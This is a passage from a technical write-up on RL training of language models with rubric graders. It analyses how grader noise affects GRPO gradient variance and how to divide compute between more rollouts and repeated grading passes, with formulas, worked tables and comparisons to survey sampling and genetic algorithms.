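Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the gradient is V/G plus a remainder that falls as 1/G². Here V is the variance of a single rollout's contribution, uᵢ(rᵢ − μ), and μ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Writing U for the average squared length of uᵢ, the third assumption gives

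V ≈ U × Var(r) − ‖E[g]‖²

The last term is the squared length of the true gradient. It is usually small compared with the first, since a single rollout says little about the right direction. The variance of the reward itself has two parts, the signal variance S (how much the grader's long-run rewards differ between rollouts) and the noise variance N divided by the number of passes m. Therefore

gradient variance ≈ U × (S + N/m) / G

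More rollouts reduce both parts of the gradient variance, while more grader passes reduce only the part from grader noise. Averaging the gradient over P prompts divides this variance by P and adds variance from the choice of prompts, which the grader does not affect.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Long answers contain more tokens, so they probably have longer uᵢ. If graders are also less consistent on them, the formula understates the noise. The 1/G rate seems more reliable. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it still holds after dividing by the standard deviation, as long as no single rollout can change the gradient too much.

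The formula also assumes that m applies to the whole reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains planners on a reward that is half a single execution result and half an estimate from repeated samples. Its upper bound on the noise variance is 1/16 + 1/(8 × samples), so more samples can't reduce the bound below a third of its one-sample value.

### Reliability

The share of reward variance that comes from lasting differences between the answers is the reliability:

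R = S / (S + N/m)

The reliability of a single grader pass is easy to estimate because it equals the within-group correlation between two such passes over the same rollouts. A grader can be reliable but inaccurate, because an error specific to one answer counts as signal if the grader repeats it on every pass.

If the grader is as consistent on the chest-pain rubric as Xie and colleagues found on mathematics rubrics, the noise variance is about 0.0023. The reliability then depends on how much the answers in a group differ.

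| Signal standard deviation in the group | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 95% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 69% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 26% | 42% | 59% |

Reliability determines how much a group can teach. The expected undivided gradient is √S × c, where c measures how strongly the directions uᵢ go with reward differences of a standard size. Dividing by the total standard deviation, √(S + N/m), turns this into √R × c and makes the variance about U/G. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is therefore

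G × R × ‖c‖² / U

Eight rollouts graded with 50% reliability are about as useful as four graded perfectly. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives the same proportionality to group size for right-or-wrong rewards without grader noise. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly finds that, for a grader with fixed error rates, the average advantage gap between good and bad answers shrinks as those rates rise.

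For a single prompt, dividing the gradient doesn't change its signal-to-noise ratio, because the division scales both equally. But in a step that combines many prompts, it changes how much each prompt counts, because groups with unreliable rewards get updates about as large as those from groups with clear differences.

### When the answers are equally good

The problem is worst when the answers in a group do not differ in quality. Suppose eight answers all meet all ten criteria of an equally weighted rubric. With perfect grading, every reward is 1.0 and every advantage is 0. If the grader wrongly fails one answer on one criterion, that answer's reward drops to 0.9 while the other seven stay at 1.0. The standard deviation is then 0.033, and the advantages are −2.65 for the misgraded answer and +0.38 for each of the others.

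In a group of eight rollouts, every advantage lies between −2.65 and 2.65. The policy gets the same update as if the eighth answer had failed all ten criteria. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) makes the general point for right-or-wrong rewards, where the size of an advantage depends only on how many rollouts are right and how many are wrong.

Even a steady grader would often introduce noise into a group. If the instability that Xie and colleagues measured is spread evenly across verdicts, about 0.86% of verdicts differ from the one the grader usually gives. A group of eight rollouts has 80 verdicts, so about half of such groups would contain at least one that differs.

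Averaging four passes halves the standard deviation of the noise, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the noise back up. If one pass in four contains the stray verdict, the eighth reward is 0.975 instead of 0.9, and the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. Averaging also makes exact ties rarer. With 320 verdicts across the four passes, the share of groups whose rewards all tie, giving zero advantages, falls from about 50% to 6%.

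*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes this kind of shrinking. It adds a small reward for prediction to the training of language-model agents. In groups where every run had failed, this reward could supply most of the remaining difference in reward between runs. The largest advantages stayed at about 7 to 9, with no trend, when the reward's coefficient was varied over a tenfold range, and training collapsed at every setting.

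With two rollouts per prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves only the sign of the reward difference (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a slide-writing model this way, with advantages of +1 and −1. The noise in the combined reward had an estimated standard deviation of 0.03. If the true rewards of two slide decks differed by 0.03, normally distributed noise of that size would give the worse deck the +1 about a quarter of the time.

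### Voting, dropping the division and setting a threshold

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a convenient way to compare remedies. For right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions of the right and wrong answers. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. The same algebra works for any two reward levels and gives the multipliers below for a group of eight with a ten-criterion rubric. The threshold in the last column skips groups with a standard deviation below 0.02.

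| Group | Standard GRPO | No division | Threshold, then division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers meet five more criteria than the other four | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Equal answers, one stray verdict in one pass | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.33 |
| Equal answers, one stray verdict averaged over four passes | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Equal answers, one stray verdict outvoted in four passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Majority voting on each criterion can restore exact ties. If instability were evenly spread, three votes would leave about 98% of the equal groups tied. However, the repeatability studies found that instability is mostly concentrated in close calls, and voting does not stabilize a verdict that is equally likely to be pass or fail. If one criterion is that uncertain for all eight answers, fewer than 1% of groups would be tied regardless of the number of votes, and each changed verdict would still move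 the reward by the full 0.1.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines a related choice in training language models to recommend items. It shows that with eight rollouts and 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups whose rewards are not all equal. When rewards are averaged over n responders, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify one responder's vote n-fold. In one run with averaged rewards, the policy diverged after about 850 steps. On another model, with output length controlled, averaged rewards did as well as 0/1 rewards, so the amplification is a worst case, not a typical outcome.

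The GRPO variant Dr. GRPO drops the division, so small differences stay small. In the table, a stray verdict then produces an update 1/11 as large as the one from the real difference, compared with 2/3 under standard GRPO. Averaging four passes reduces this to about 1/46, so extra samples keep their full benefit.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with eight rollouts per prompt. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics with exact 0/1 rewards. Li and colleagues attribute the harm from division to noise in closely clustered rewards, but their rewards came from a trained scoring model, which presumably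 gives the same answer the same score every time. The result therefore supports the idea that magnifying small differences is harmful, but it doesn't show that random grader noise was the cause.

Dropping the division also has a drawback. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, standard GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. When only one answer in eight succeeds, the rewards have a small spread because the prompt is hard, and dividing by that spread gives the prompt more weight.

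Setting a minimum spread keeps the division by the standard deviation but skips groups whose rewards vary less than that minimum. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards only groups with a spread of exactly zero, which is rare when rewards are averaged. Standard implementations also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, often 0.000001, but grader noise is thousands of times larger.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) uses a stronger filter. The method ranks the prompts in each step by reward variance and trains on the highest-ranked ones, up to a set share of the total variance. With GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised peak success by 9.0 points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and by 1.2 and 2.2 points on two mathematics tasks. It lowered peak success by 3.0 points on FrozenLake, a navigation game.

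The filter doesn't separate signal from noise, since both add to the spread. When Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake's moves more random in a separate test, filtering helped up to 50% randomness, but the benefit was gone at 80%. To exclude grader noise, the threshold would have to be higher than the spread that noise alone produces, so it would also discard groups with small real differences. Extra grader passes lower the noise and allow a lower threshold, which seems a better use for them than feeding their averages straight into standard GRPO.

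### Grader noise compared with real gaps

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied graders that score a travel plan for two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They write the observed gap between a plan and its group's mean as the true gap plus the plan's own error minus the group's average error. Their signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the variance of the true gaps divided by the variance of the errors. For a plan one standard deviation from the mean, with normally distributed independent errors, the chance that its advantage has the right sign is

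Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight this gives 78% at an SNR of 0.5, 86% at 1, 93% at 2 and 98% at 4. If all the error is random, an SNR of 1 is a reliability of 50%. Averaging four passes would then raise the SNR from 0.5 to 2, and the chance of a correct sign from 78% to 93%. Most plans lie closer to the mean, where errors are more frequent.

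Zheng and colleagues measured the errors by having three models grade 60 plans on a scale from 1 to 10 at temperature zero. Each plan appeared five times unchanged and in 55 reworded or rearranged versions with the same content. For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travelers, the score variance was 0.42 across exact repeats and 1.10 across the altered versions. Gemini 3 Flash always gave an unchanged plan the same score, but it raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 when the plan covered the travelers in a different order.

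Grading the same text repeatedly cannot remove that sensitivity to wording. The graders scored each version once, so the variance of 1.10 presumably includes the repeat noise. Subtracting that noise leaves about 0.68 that more repeats would not reduce. If the true scores of plans in a group had a standard deviation of one point, unlimited repeats would raise the chance of a correct sign from about 85% to 90%.

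That one-point spread is an assumption. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the true gaps in real training groups either, and their SNR values are illustrative. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with four kinds of reward, but less noisy rewards did not reliably produce better plans. With Gemini 3 Flash and eight travelers, rubric scoring had about half the rewording variance of a single overall score (0.82 against 1.57), but training on it produced slightly worse plans (group utility of 6.31 against 6.50). Their own method reached 7.07, but it also changed how the reward weighs the travelers, so lower noise may not explain the gain.

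### As the policy improves

Signal variance probably falls during training, because a better policy produces answers that meet mostly the same criteria. If each answer meets each of ten equally weighted criteria independently with probability 0.9, the signal variance is 0.009, and with a noise variance of 0.00085 one grading pass has a reliability of 91%. If the probability rises to 0.99 and the noise stays the same, the signal variance falls to 0.00099 and the reliability to 54%.

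Answers become more alike in at least some runs. Li and colleagues found that standard GRPO cut the number of distinct answers their Llama model gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, from 5.28 to 2.08. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that verdict flips keep the standard deviation of a group's rewards above zero even on prompts the policy nearly always gets right. Without the flips, the groups for those prompts would have dropped out of training.

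However, the noise may also change, because a criterion that an answer clearly meets should get a steadier verdict than a borderline one. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, averaged over the four traveler counts, both models had the highest repeat variance on medium-quality plans. Qwen3.5-Plus had a variance of 0.19 on low-quality plans, 0.43 on medium ones and 0.23 on high-quality ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 0.41, 1.15 and 0.76. Reliability falls only if the signal shrinks faster than the noise.

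None of these studies measured both quantities over a training run. Doing so would only require scoring a sample of groups with the rubric a second time at several checkpoints. A drop in the correlation between the two sets of scores would show that reliability had fallen.

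## The best split of a fixed budget

The gradient variance is U × (S + N/m) / G. Another rubric pass shrinks only the part that comes from grader noise, N/m, while more rollouts shrink the whole expression. Both draw on the same compute budget, so the better choice depends on how much compute each takes.

A rollout with m passes costs a(1 + mρ), so a budget of C per prompt pays for

G = C / (a(1 + mρ))

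rollouts. Substituting this into the variance gives

gradient variance ≈ (Ua/C) × (S + N/m) × (1 + mρ)

The factor Ua/C doesn't depend on m. The rest multiplies out to

S + Nρ + Smρ + N/m

and only the last two terms change with the number of passes. Smρ grows because more passes leave fewer rollouts, and N/m shrinks because averaging removes noise. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, Sρ − N/m², is zero:

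m* = √((N/S) / ρ)

Extra grader passes therefore help more when the grader's noise is large relative to the real differences between answers, and when a pass takes little compute relative to a rollout. The square root weakens both effects, so four times the noise variance justifies only twice as many passes. The best number of passes per rollout doesn't depend on the budget C, so doubling the budget doubles the best number of rollouts and leaves the passes per rollout unchanged.

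In practice m is a whole number and at least 1. Going from m passes to m + 1 adds Sρ to the expression and removes N/m − N/(m + 1), which equals N/(m(m + 1)). The extra pass pays only if

(N/S) / ρ > m(m + 1)

The left side must exceed 2 to justify a second pass, 6 for a third and 56 for an eighth. A similar calculation shows that m passes beat a single pass whenever the left side exceeds m. Eight passes can therefore be better than one even when the best number is much smaller than eight.

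If generating rollouts takes no compute, one grading pass per rollout is always best. Each rollout then uses mb of compute, so the quantity to minimize is b(Sm + N), which increases with m. Grading a new rollout once gives a new draw of grader noise, as a repeated pass does, but it also samples a new answer.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change the optimal m for a single prompt, because the squared signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to G times the reliability, which the same m maximizes.

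The derivation keeps the number of prompts fixed, so extra passes mean smaller groups. Keeping groups of eight and training on fewer prompts instead would also increase the variance from the choice of prompts. If T is the variance of the true gradient between prompts, this shifts the optimum just as adding GT/U to S would, so the best number of passes is lower.

### Three worked cases

The cases below use a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria and assume that errors on different criteria are independent. Xie and colleagues measured the 98.3% agreement rate on mathematics rubrics, while the 90% rate and both signal standard deviations are assumed. With a signal standard deviation of 0.15, answers typically differ from the group's average by 1.5 of the ten criteria.

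| Signal standard deviation | Agreement between passes | N/S | 2nd pass pays if ρ is below | 3rd pass | 8th pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 98.3% | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |
| 0.15 | 90% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.036 |

In the first case, a second rubric pass is worthwhile only if each pass uses less than a fiftieth of the compute of a rollout. The estimated ratio is much higher, at about 0.3 for *RubricEM*, which grades a whole rubric in one call, and 2.4 for separate calls. In the second case, the threshold is higher but still below 0.3. Repeated grading makes sense at ordinary compute ratios only in the third case, where the answers differ by about half a criterion and the grader is fairly noisy.

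When a grading pass takes as much compute as generating a rollout (a ratio of 1), each rollout takes 2a in total with one pass and 3a with two. The compute for eight rollouts graded once is therefore enough for 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3, rollouts graded twice. A step with 32 prompts would have about 171 rollouts instead of 256, in groups of five or six. With total compute fixed, the second pass raises the gradient variance by 47% in the first case and by 36% in the second. It makes no difference in the third case, where the threshold ratio is exactly 1.

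Even calling this a tie slightly overstates the value of the second pass, because the variance formula leaves out a remainder that matters more in small groups. When rewards are only weakly related to the directions uᵢ, correcting for the subtraction of the group's own mean replaces G with G − 1, and the second pass then does about 8% worse.

The formula also applies to the earlier comparison between 8 rollouts with eight grader passes each and about 21 rollouts with one pass each. The two options use the same compute when a grader pass takes 0.3 times as much compute as a rollout. The 21 rollouts give lower gradient variance in all three cases, by 60%, 55% and 8%. In the third case, three passes on each of about 14 rollouts would do better still, with variance 19% below that of the 21 rollouts.

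Grader inconsistency can justify only so much repeated grading, because the variance of a yes-or-no verdict is at most 0.25, that of a fair coin flip. With ten criteria and a signal standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold for a second pass is therefore at most 0.56 for any grader whose errors are independent.

Shorter rubrics have more noise, but often more signal too. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the grader judged each answer only as right or wrong, and did so eight times. Suppose such a grader accepts half of all answers, and two of its verdicts on the same answer match 90% of the time. One verdict then has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.05 is noise and 0.20 is signal, so N/S is 0.25, close to the second case. Eight verdicts would beat one only if each took less than about 3% of the compute of a rollout. That could be true of a small grader checking long solutions.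 The formula also leaves out the benefit of fewer silent groups.

### Estimating the threshold for a particular run

Nobody needs to know N and S separately to use the rule. The correlation between two passes over the same groups estimates the reliability R of a single pass, and N/S equals (1 − R)/R. A second pass pays only if

R < 1 / (1 + 2ρ)

The reliability must be below 91% at a price ratio of 0.05, 62.5% at 0.3, 33% at 1, and 17% at 2.4.

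This way of estimating the ratio also doesn't assume that errors are independent. If the errors on any two of the ten criteria have a correlation of 0.2, the noise variance is 2.8 times as high as with independent errors. The thresholds for a second pass rise by the same factor, to 0.05, 0.31 and 2.8 in the three cases, so the second case would barely justify a second pass at a price ratio of 0.3.

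Prompt caching has a similar effect, because a repeated pass may cost less than the first. With unequal prices, a second pass pays only if it raises the total cost of a rollout and its grading by less than a fraction

(1 − R) / (1 + R)

In the three cases this comes to 1.9%, 10% and 50%. Suppose that caching cuts the compute for a repeat pass to a quarter of that for the first. If a rollout takes compute a and the first pass takes 0.3a, the second pass adds 0.075a to a total of 1.3a, or 5.8%. It is then worthwhile in the second case, where it would not be without caching. The rule that one pass is best when rollouts take no compute also assumes that every pass takes the same amount.

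The choice of grader may change ρ more than anything else does. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and colleagues compared two graders, one of which took 10.7 times as long as the other. If both were equally noisy, the faster one would justify 3.3 times as many passes. But it probably has much less random noise to average out, since it doesn't sample any text.

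Rollouts and grading passes should both be measured by how much they use of whatever resource limits the run. When a run has spare GPUs but too little grading capacity, as in *RubricEM*, an extra rollout uses almost none of the limiting resource except for its grading, so one grading pass per rollout is best. If grading runs on separate machines that would otherwise sit idle, extra passes use almost none of the limiting resource until those machines become the bottleneck.

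The formula works poorly for one kind of prompt. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, S is close to zero and m* becomes very large. Many passes are then the most efficient way to measure the tiny differences between answers, but the compute would be more useful on a prompt with more to learn from. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) makes a related proposal, which is to divide a fixed number of rollouts unevenly between prompts. In its example, a moderately difficult question gets 4 rollouts and a hard one gets 12, instead of 8 each, which gives the hard question a better chance of producing at least one correct answer. It would make sense to divide passes unevenly too.

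### A theorem about noisy rewards

Timor and colleagues studied nearly the same choice, whether to use a fixed budget for many noisy rewards or fewer accurate ones. Their training setup was different, with an agent practicing inside a learned simulation of its environment and a learned model supplying the rewards, but their answer applies to REINFORCE in general.

Their theorem concerns n independent rollouts of H steps each. Every step has its own reward, with independent noise that has mean zero and variance σ². The gradient is then still correct on average, and its variance satisfies

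Var(noisy) ≤ Var(noise-free) + σ²HW² / (n(1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. W² is the largest squared gradient length at any step of a rollout, averaged over rollouts.

The proof fixes a rollout and averages over the noise. The noise has mean zero whatever the agent did, so it adds nothing to the gradient on average. An error in one step's reward changes the credit for that step and every earlier one, but discounting limits the combined effect to a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The H errors are independent, so their variances add, and averaging over n rollouts divides the total variance by n.

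This bound is useless without discounting, because its denominator is zero when γ is 1. With rubric rewards, though, each rollout gets only one reward, at the end, so the same argument gives an exact value for the extra variance, σ²U/n. Substituting σ² = N/m and n = G gives U × N/(mG), which is the noise part of the variance formula.

### Fidelity or quantity

A corollary of the theorem deals with the budget. Let c be the amount spent on grading each rollout and σ²(c) the noise variance that this amount buys. A grading budget B covers n = B/c rollouts, so the bound on the noise-induced variance is proportional to

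Φ(c) = c × σ²(c)

and the best c is the one that makes Φ smallest. Timor and colleagues work through three possible curves.

In the first case, noise falls as a power of the compute used to grade each rollout, σ²(c) = A/cᵖ. If p is above 1, accuracy improves faster than compute increases, so the most accurate grading available is best. If p is below 1, it is better to use the grading that takes the least compute and run more rollouts. If p = 1, the amount of grading compute per rollout makes no difference.

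The second curve falls linearly from σ₀² at almost no compute to zero at a finite amount of compute, c_max. Φ is then a parabola that peaks at c_max/2, so the two extremes are equally good and everything in between is worse.

The third curve, σ²(c) = F + A/c, has a noise floor F that more grading compute cannot remove. Here Φ = Fc + A, which increases with c, so the grading that uses the least compute is best.

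Repeated rubric passes follow the first curve with p exactly 1, because m passes use mb compute and leave a noise variance of N/m. Φ equals Nb for any m, so the corollary gives no reason to prefer one pass to eight.

This happens because the corollary includes only the cost of grading and minimizes only the variance due to noise. The policy's answers also differ from one another, and this signal variance, S, adds more to the gradient variance when there are fewer rollouts. Including it changes the quantity to minimize to c(S + Nb/c) = Sc + Nb. This has the same form as the third curve, with S in place of the noise floor, so one pass becomes the best choice.

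Adding the cost of the rollout changes the answer again. The quantity to minimize is now

(a + c) × (S + σ²(c))

For repeated passes, the minimum is at c = √(aNb/S). Dividing this by b gives the number of passes, √(Na/(Sb)), which is the m* derived above. The same change affects all three curves.

| Noise variance when grading costs c | Best c if only grading costs money and only noise counts | Best c if a rollout costs a and signal variance counts |
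|---|---|---|
| A/cᵖ | Lowest possible if p < 1, any if p = 1, highest possible if p > 1 | In between for every p; √(aA/S) if p = 1 |
| σ₀²(1 − c/c_max) | Close to zero or c_max | c_max if σ₀²/S > c_max/a, otherwise close to zero |
| F + A/c | Lowest possible | √(aA/(S + F)) |

The second row could describe a choice between a noisy grader that uses little compute and one that uses more but gives the same verdict every time. The two are equally good if only the noise counts. If the differences between answers also count, the noisy grader is better when rollouts take no compute, but the consistent one is better once each rollout takes enough.

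The third row applies to graders that react to wording. In the travel-plan study by Zheng and colleagues, the noise variance was 0.42 and the floor about 0.68. Again assuming a standard deviation of one point for the true scores in a group, the threshold for a second grader pass is a grader-to-rollout compute ratio of 0.21 without the floor and 0.125 with it. More rollouts can average out these errors if the errors are unrelated to the plan's quality.

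Timor and colleagues tested some parts of their theory numerically, such as how many examples to collect for the simulation and how many for the reward model. They did not test the theorem on noise or the corollary.

### When the grader is biased

The theorem requires noise that averages to zero, and a further result by Timor and colleagues covers the case where it doesn't. Suppose that the grader adds a bias to the reward that depends on what the policy wrote, and let B(θ) be the average total bias under a policy with weights θ. The expected squared error of the gradient is then

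Var(one rollout) / n + ‖∇B(θ)‖²

The first term falls as the number of rollouts grows, but the second stays the same. This is because a biased reward defines a slightly different task, and the usual estimator finds the correct gradient for that task. More rollouts therefore only bring the estimate closer to that task's gradient, not to the gradient of the intended task.

More rubric passes also reduce only the first term. No split of the budget corrects a grader bias that depends on the answer, such as the chest-pain grader's strictness about red-flag symptoms. A bias shared by all answers does no harm because it has no gradient.

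The bias term contains neither m nor G, so it doesn't change m*, but it makes the choice of split less important. If half of the squared error is bias, for example, a split that lowers the variance by 20% lowers the total error by only 10%. As the budget grows, the variance keeps falling and bias makes up more of the remaining error. At some point it must be better to put resources into a clearer rubric or a more accurate grader than into more passes or rollouts.

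### The same formula in household surveys

Survey statisticians derived this formula decades before anyone trained a language model. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) applies it to interview surveys in developing countries. A survey team first picks areas, called clusters, then lists every household in each and interviews some of the residents. Adding a cluster is expensive because of the travel and listing, while another interview in the same cluster is fairly cheap.

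With n clusters and m interviews in each, the cost is c₁n + c₂nm, where c₁ is the cost of a cluster and c₂ the cost of an interview. The best number of interviews per cluster is

m* = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − R)/R)

Here R is the intracluster correlation, a measure of how similar people in the same cluster are. A cluster corresponds to a rollout, an interview to a rubric pass, and R to the reliability of a single pass. The cost ratio c₁/c₂ is 1/ρ. Aliaga and Ren take the basic result from the 1977 edition of William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques*. Their main contribution is to express it in terms of R, which they estimate from earlier surveys.

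Surveys usually need many interviews per cluster. For contraceptive use among married women in eight countries, the intracluster correlation was between 0.023 and 0.084, and a cluster cost 10 to 52 times as much as an interview, so the best number of interviews per cluster was between 13 and 47. Rubric grading usually needs fewer passes per answer because a single pass is usually a much better guide to the answer's long-run reward than one woman's response is to her area's average. With a correlation of 0.05 and a cost ratio of 20, the formula gives 19 interviews. With the same ratio and the 82% reliability from the second worked case, it gives 2 passes.

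The survey data also show that missing the optimum by a moderate amount increases the standard error only slightly. The survey in Haiti interviewed 33 women per cluster when 13 would have been best, which made its standard error 11% larger than necessary. In Ethiopia the survey interviewed 34 when 15 would have been best, and the standard error was 9% larger. In the other six countries it was at most 3% larger.

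The total variance also changes little near the best number of rubric passes, m*. At m*, the two terms that depend on m are equal and make up at most half of the total variance. Using twice or half as many passes raises their sum by 25%, and the total by at most 12.5%. A rough estimate of N/S is therefore enough, since a fourfold error changes m* only by a factor of two. Larger errors in m can increase the variance much more. In the first worked case, with a compute ratio of 0.3, eight passes give about two and a half times the variance of one pass.

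Aliaga and Ren also discuss a cost function with an extra term for travel between clusters, which grows with the square root of the number of clusters. The optimum has no simple formula, so they find it by repeated approximation. Training time isn't strictly proportional to the number of rollouts either, because a step often has to wait for its slowest rollout. In such a run, measuring the time each candidate split takes would be more reliable than assuming a fixed ratio between the time for a rollout and the time for a grader sample.

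### Noisy evaluation in evolutionary search

Genetic algorithms are a closer analogy to the training problem. They keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, and build the next generation from the better ones. If the scores are noisy, the programmer can evaluate each candidate more carefully or evaluate more candidates.

In *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) analyzed how to divide effort within each generation. They showed that less accurate evaluations sometimes make search more efficient, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images.

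A later analysis, *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning*, considers candidates scored by their errors on a batch of training examples. A small batch gives a noisy score. If each evaluation uses a fresh batch, a larger population can remove the effect of this noise, and one can then calculate the batch size that minimizes computing time. The result applies to very large problems with weak selection, where better-scoring candidates have only a slight advantage in each generation.

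Weak selection resembles GRPO's small updates, in which one misgraded answer moves the policy only slightly and later groups can correct the error. With strong selection, a few lucky scores could determine the whole next generation, so careful evaluation would presumably matter more. The genetic results therefore suggest that a larger number of candidates can make up for noisy scores, but their exact optima don't carry over to language models.

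### An experiment that would test the formula

No published experiment in rubric training appears to vary the number of grader samples (m) and the number of rollouts (G) together under a fixed compute budget. A few studies vary one relevant quantity. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) raised the number of rollouts from 8 to 128. The score on one task rose from 0.17 to 0.65 at 64 rollouts, then fell to 0.55, while the score on another rose from 0.53 to 0.64. These comparisons did not hold compute equal, since the largest group had 16 times as many rollouts as the smallest. The study also reports that the grader's capacity limits group size in practice, and one grader pass should be best under that constraint.

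Yazdani and colleagues cut grader requests by 49% by grading only part of each rubric, which reduces the number of criteria graded but leaves the number of passes unchanged. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained with pairs of graders, left some rollouts out of the update, and tested reusing them 10, 20 or 50 steps later. With one pair of graders, this gave scores of about 0.28, compared with 0.34 without the reuse. If that result is typical, reusing discarded rollouts later does not recover their value, so all the compute used for them should be counted in *a*.

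A direct test could use a grader that takes as much compute per pass as generating one rollout, and give each prompt enough compute to generate 24 ungraded rollouts. That budget allows 12 rollouts with one grading pass each, 8 with two, 6 with three or 4 with five. The table gives the predicted gradient variance relative to one pass. The last column assumes a very inconsistent grader, with 60% agreement, to include a case where repeated grading should do better than a single pass.

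| Passes | Rollouts per prompt | Signal SD 0.15, 90% agreement | Signal SD 0.05, 90% agreement | Signal SD 0.05, 60% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.76 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.40 | 0.87 |

The way to check these numbers with the least compute would be to freeze a policy. A researcher could sample 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, grade each answer eight times and store the gradient of each answer's log-probability. Drawing random groups from this pool would simulate every split in the table, and the spread of the resulting gradients would show whether the formula holds. If grading an answer once takes as much compute as generating it, this check would use as much compute as 150 training steps with 32 prompts each. The smallest groups will probably do somewhat worse than the table predicts, because the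 formula leaves out the remainder.

Training runs would still be needed to show whether lower gradient variance produces a better policy. Each split would need several runs, because variation between runs could easily hide the effect of a 10% or 20% difference in gradient variance. Each would also need its own learning rate, because a noisier gradient usually calls for smaller steps. A sensible first comparison would omit the division by the standard deviation, which complicates the effect of noise, and a second would include it. People or a stronger grader should judge the final answers, so that a policy doesn't get credit for exploiting the training grader.

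The first condition in the table is the most informative to run because the predicted gap is large. If five grader passes on four rollouts matched one pass on twelve in that condition, gradient variance would be a poor guide to how to split the budget.

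## What additional rollouts buy

In the budget formula, the benefit of an extra rollout is lower gradient variance. A larger group also has benefits that the formula doesn't count directly. Its mean reward is a more accurate baseline, its rollouts are less likely to all get the same reward and so provide no gradient, and it is more likely to include a rare good answer that the policy can learn from. If these effects are large, the formula undervalues rollouts, and repeated grading is even harder to justify than the formula implies.

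Of the benefits of additional rollouts, a more accurate baseline seems to matter least. Zhou and colleagues compared GRPO's gradient with that of an idealized method that uses the policy's true average reward on each prompt as its baseline. On 500 arithmetic questions, the two methods' errors were close with groups of 8 rollouts and almost identical with groups of 32.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the same thing in training. They compared runs using 256 and 64 rollouts per prompt with a third run that generated 256, calculated the advantages from all of them, and updated the policy on a random 64. The third run did no better than the 64-rollout run, while the run that trained on all 256 did best. Grading rollouts only to improve the baseline would therefore waste grader calls. They attribute the best run's success to broader exploration, but that run's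 updates also averaged over four times as many rollouts, so lower variance could explain it too.

### Silent groups with right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose that a rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A group of G rollouts is silent if all of them succeed or all of them fail, which happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

On a hard prompt, nearly all of this comes from the second term, the chance that no rollout succeeds, so avoiding silent groups and finding rare good answers are almost the same benefit. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a prompt with a 1% success rate needs 100 rollouts on average before its group contains both a success and a failure, and 229 rollouts for a 90% chance of containing both.

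Bay and Yearick also work out how much a small group weakens GRPO's average update. In a simplified policy with one parameter per prompt, a group of G gives roughly this fraction of the update from a very large group:

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

The approximation is too optimistic for small groups on hard prompts, so the table uses the exact values. Its last column gives the same fraction when GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

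| Success rate p | Group size G | Silent groups | Average update, standard GRPO | Average update, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.8% | 93% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 32 | Almost none | 98% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 66% | 54% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 32 | 19% | 86% | 97% |

Reaching 95% of the large-group update under standard GRPO takes 11 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 and 69 at 0.05.

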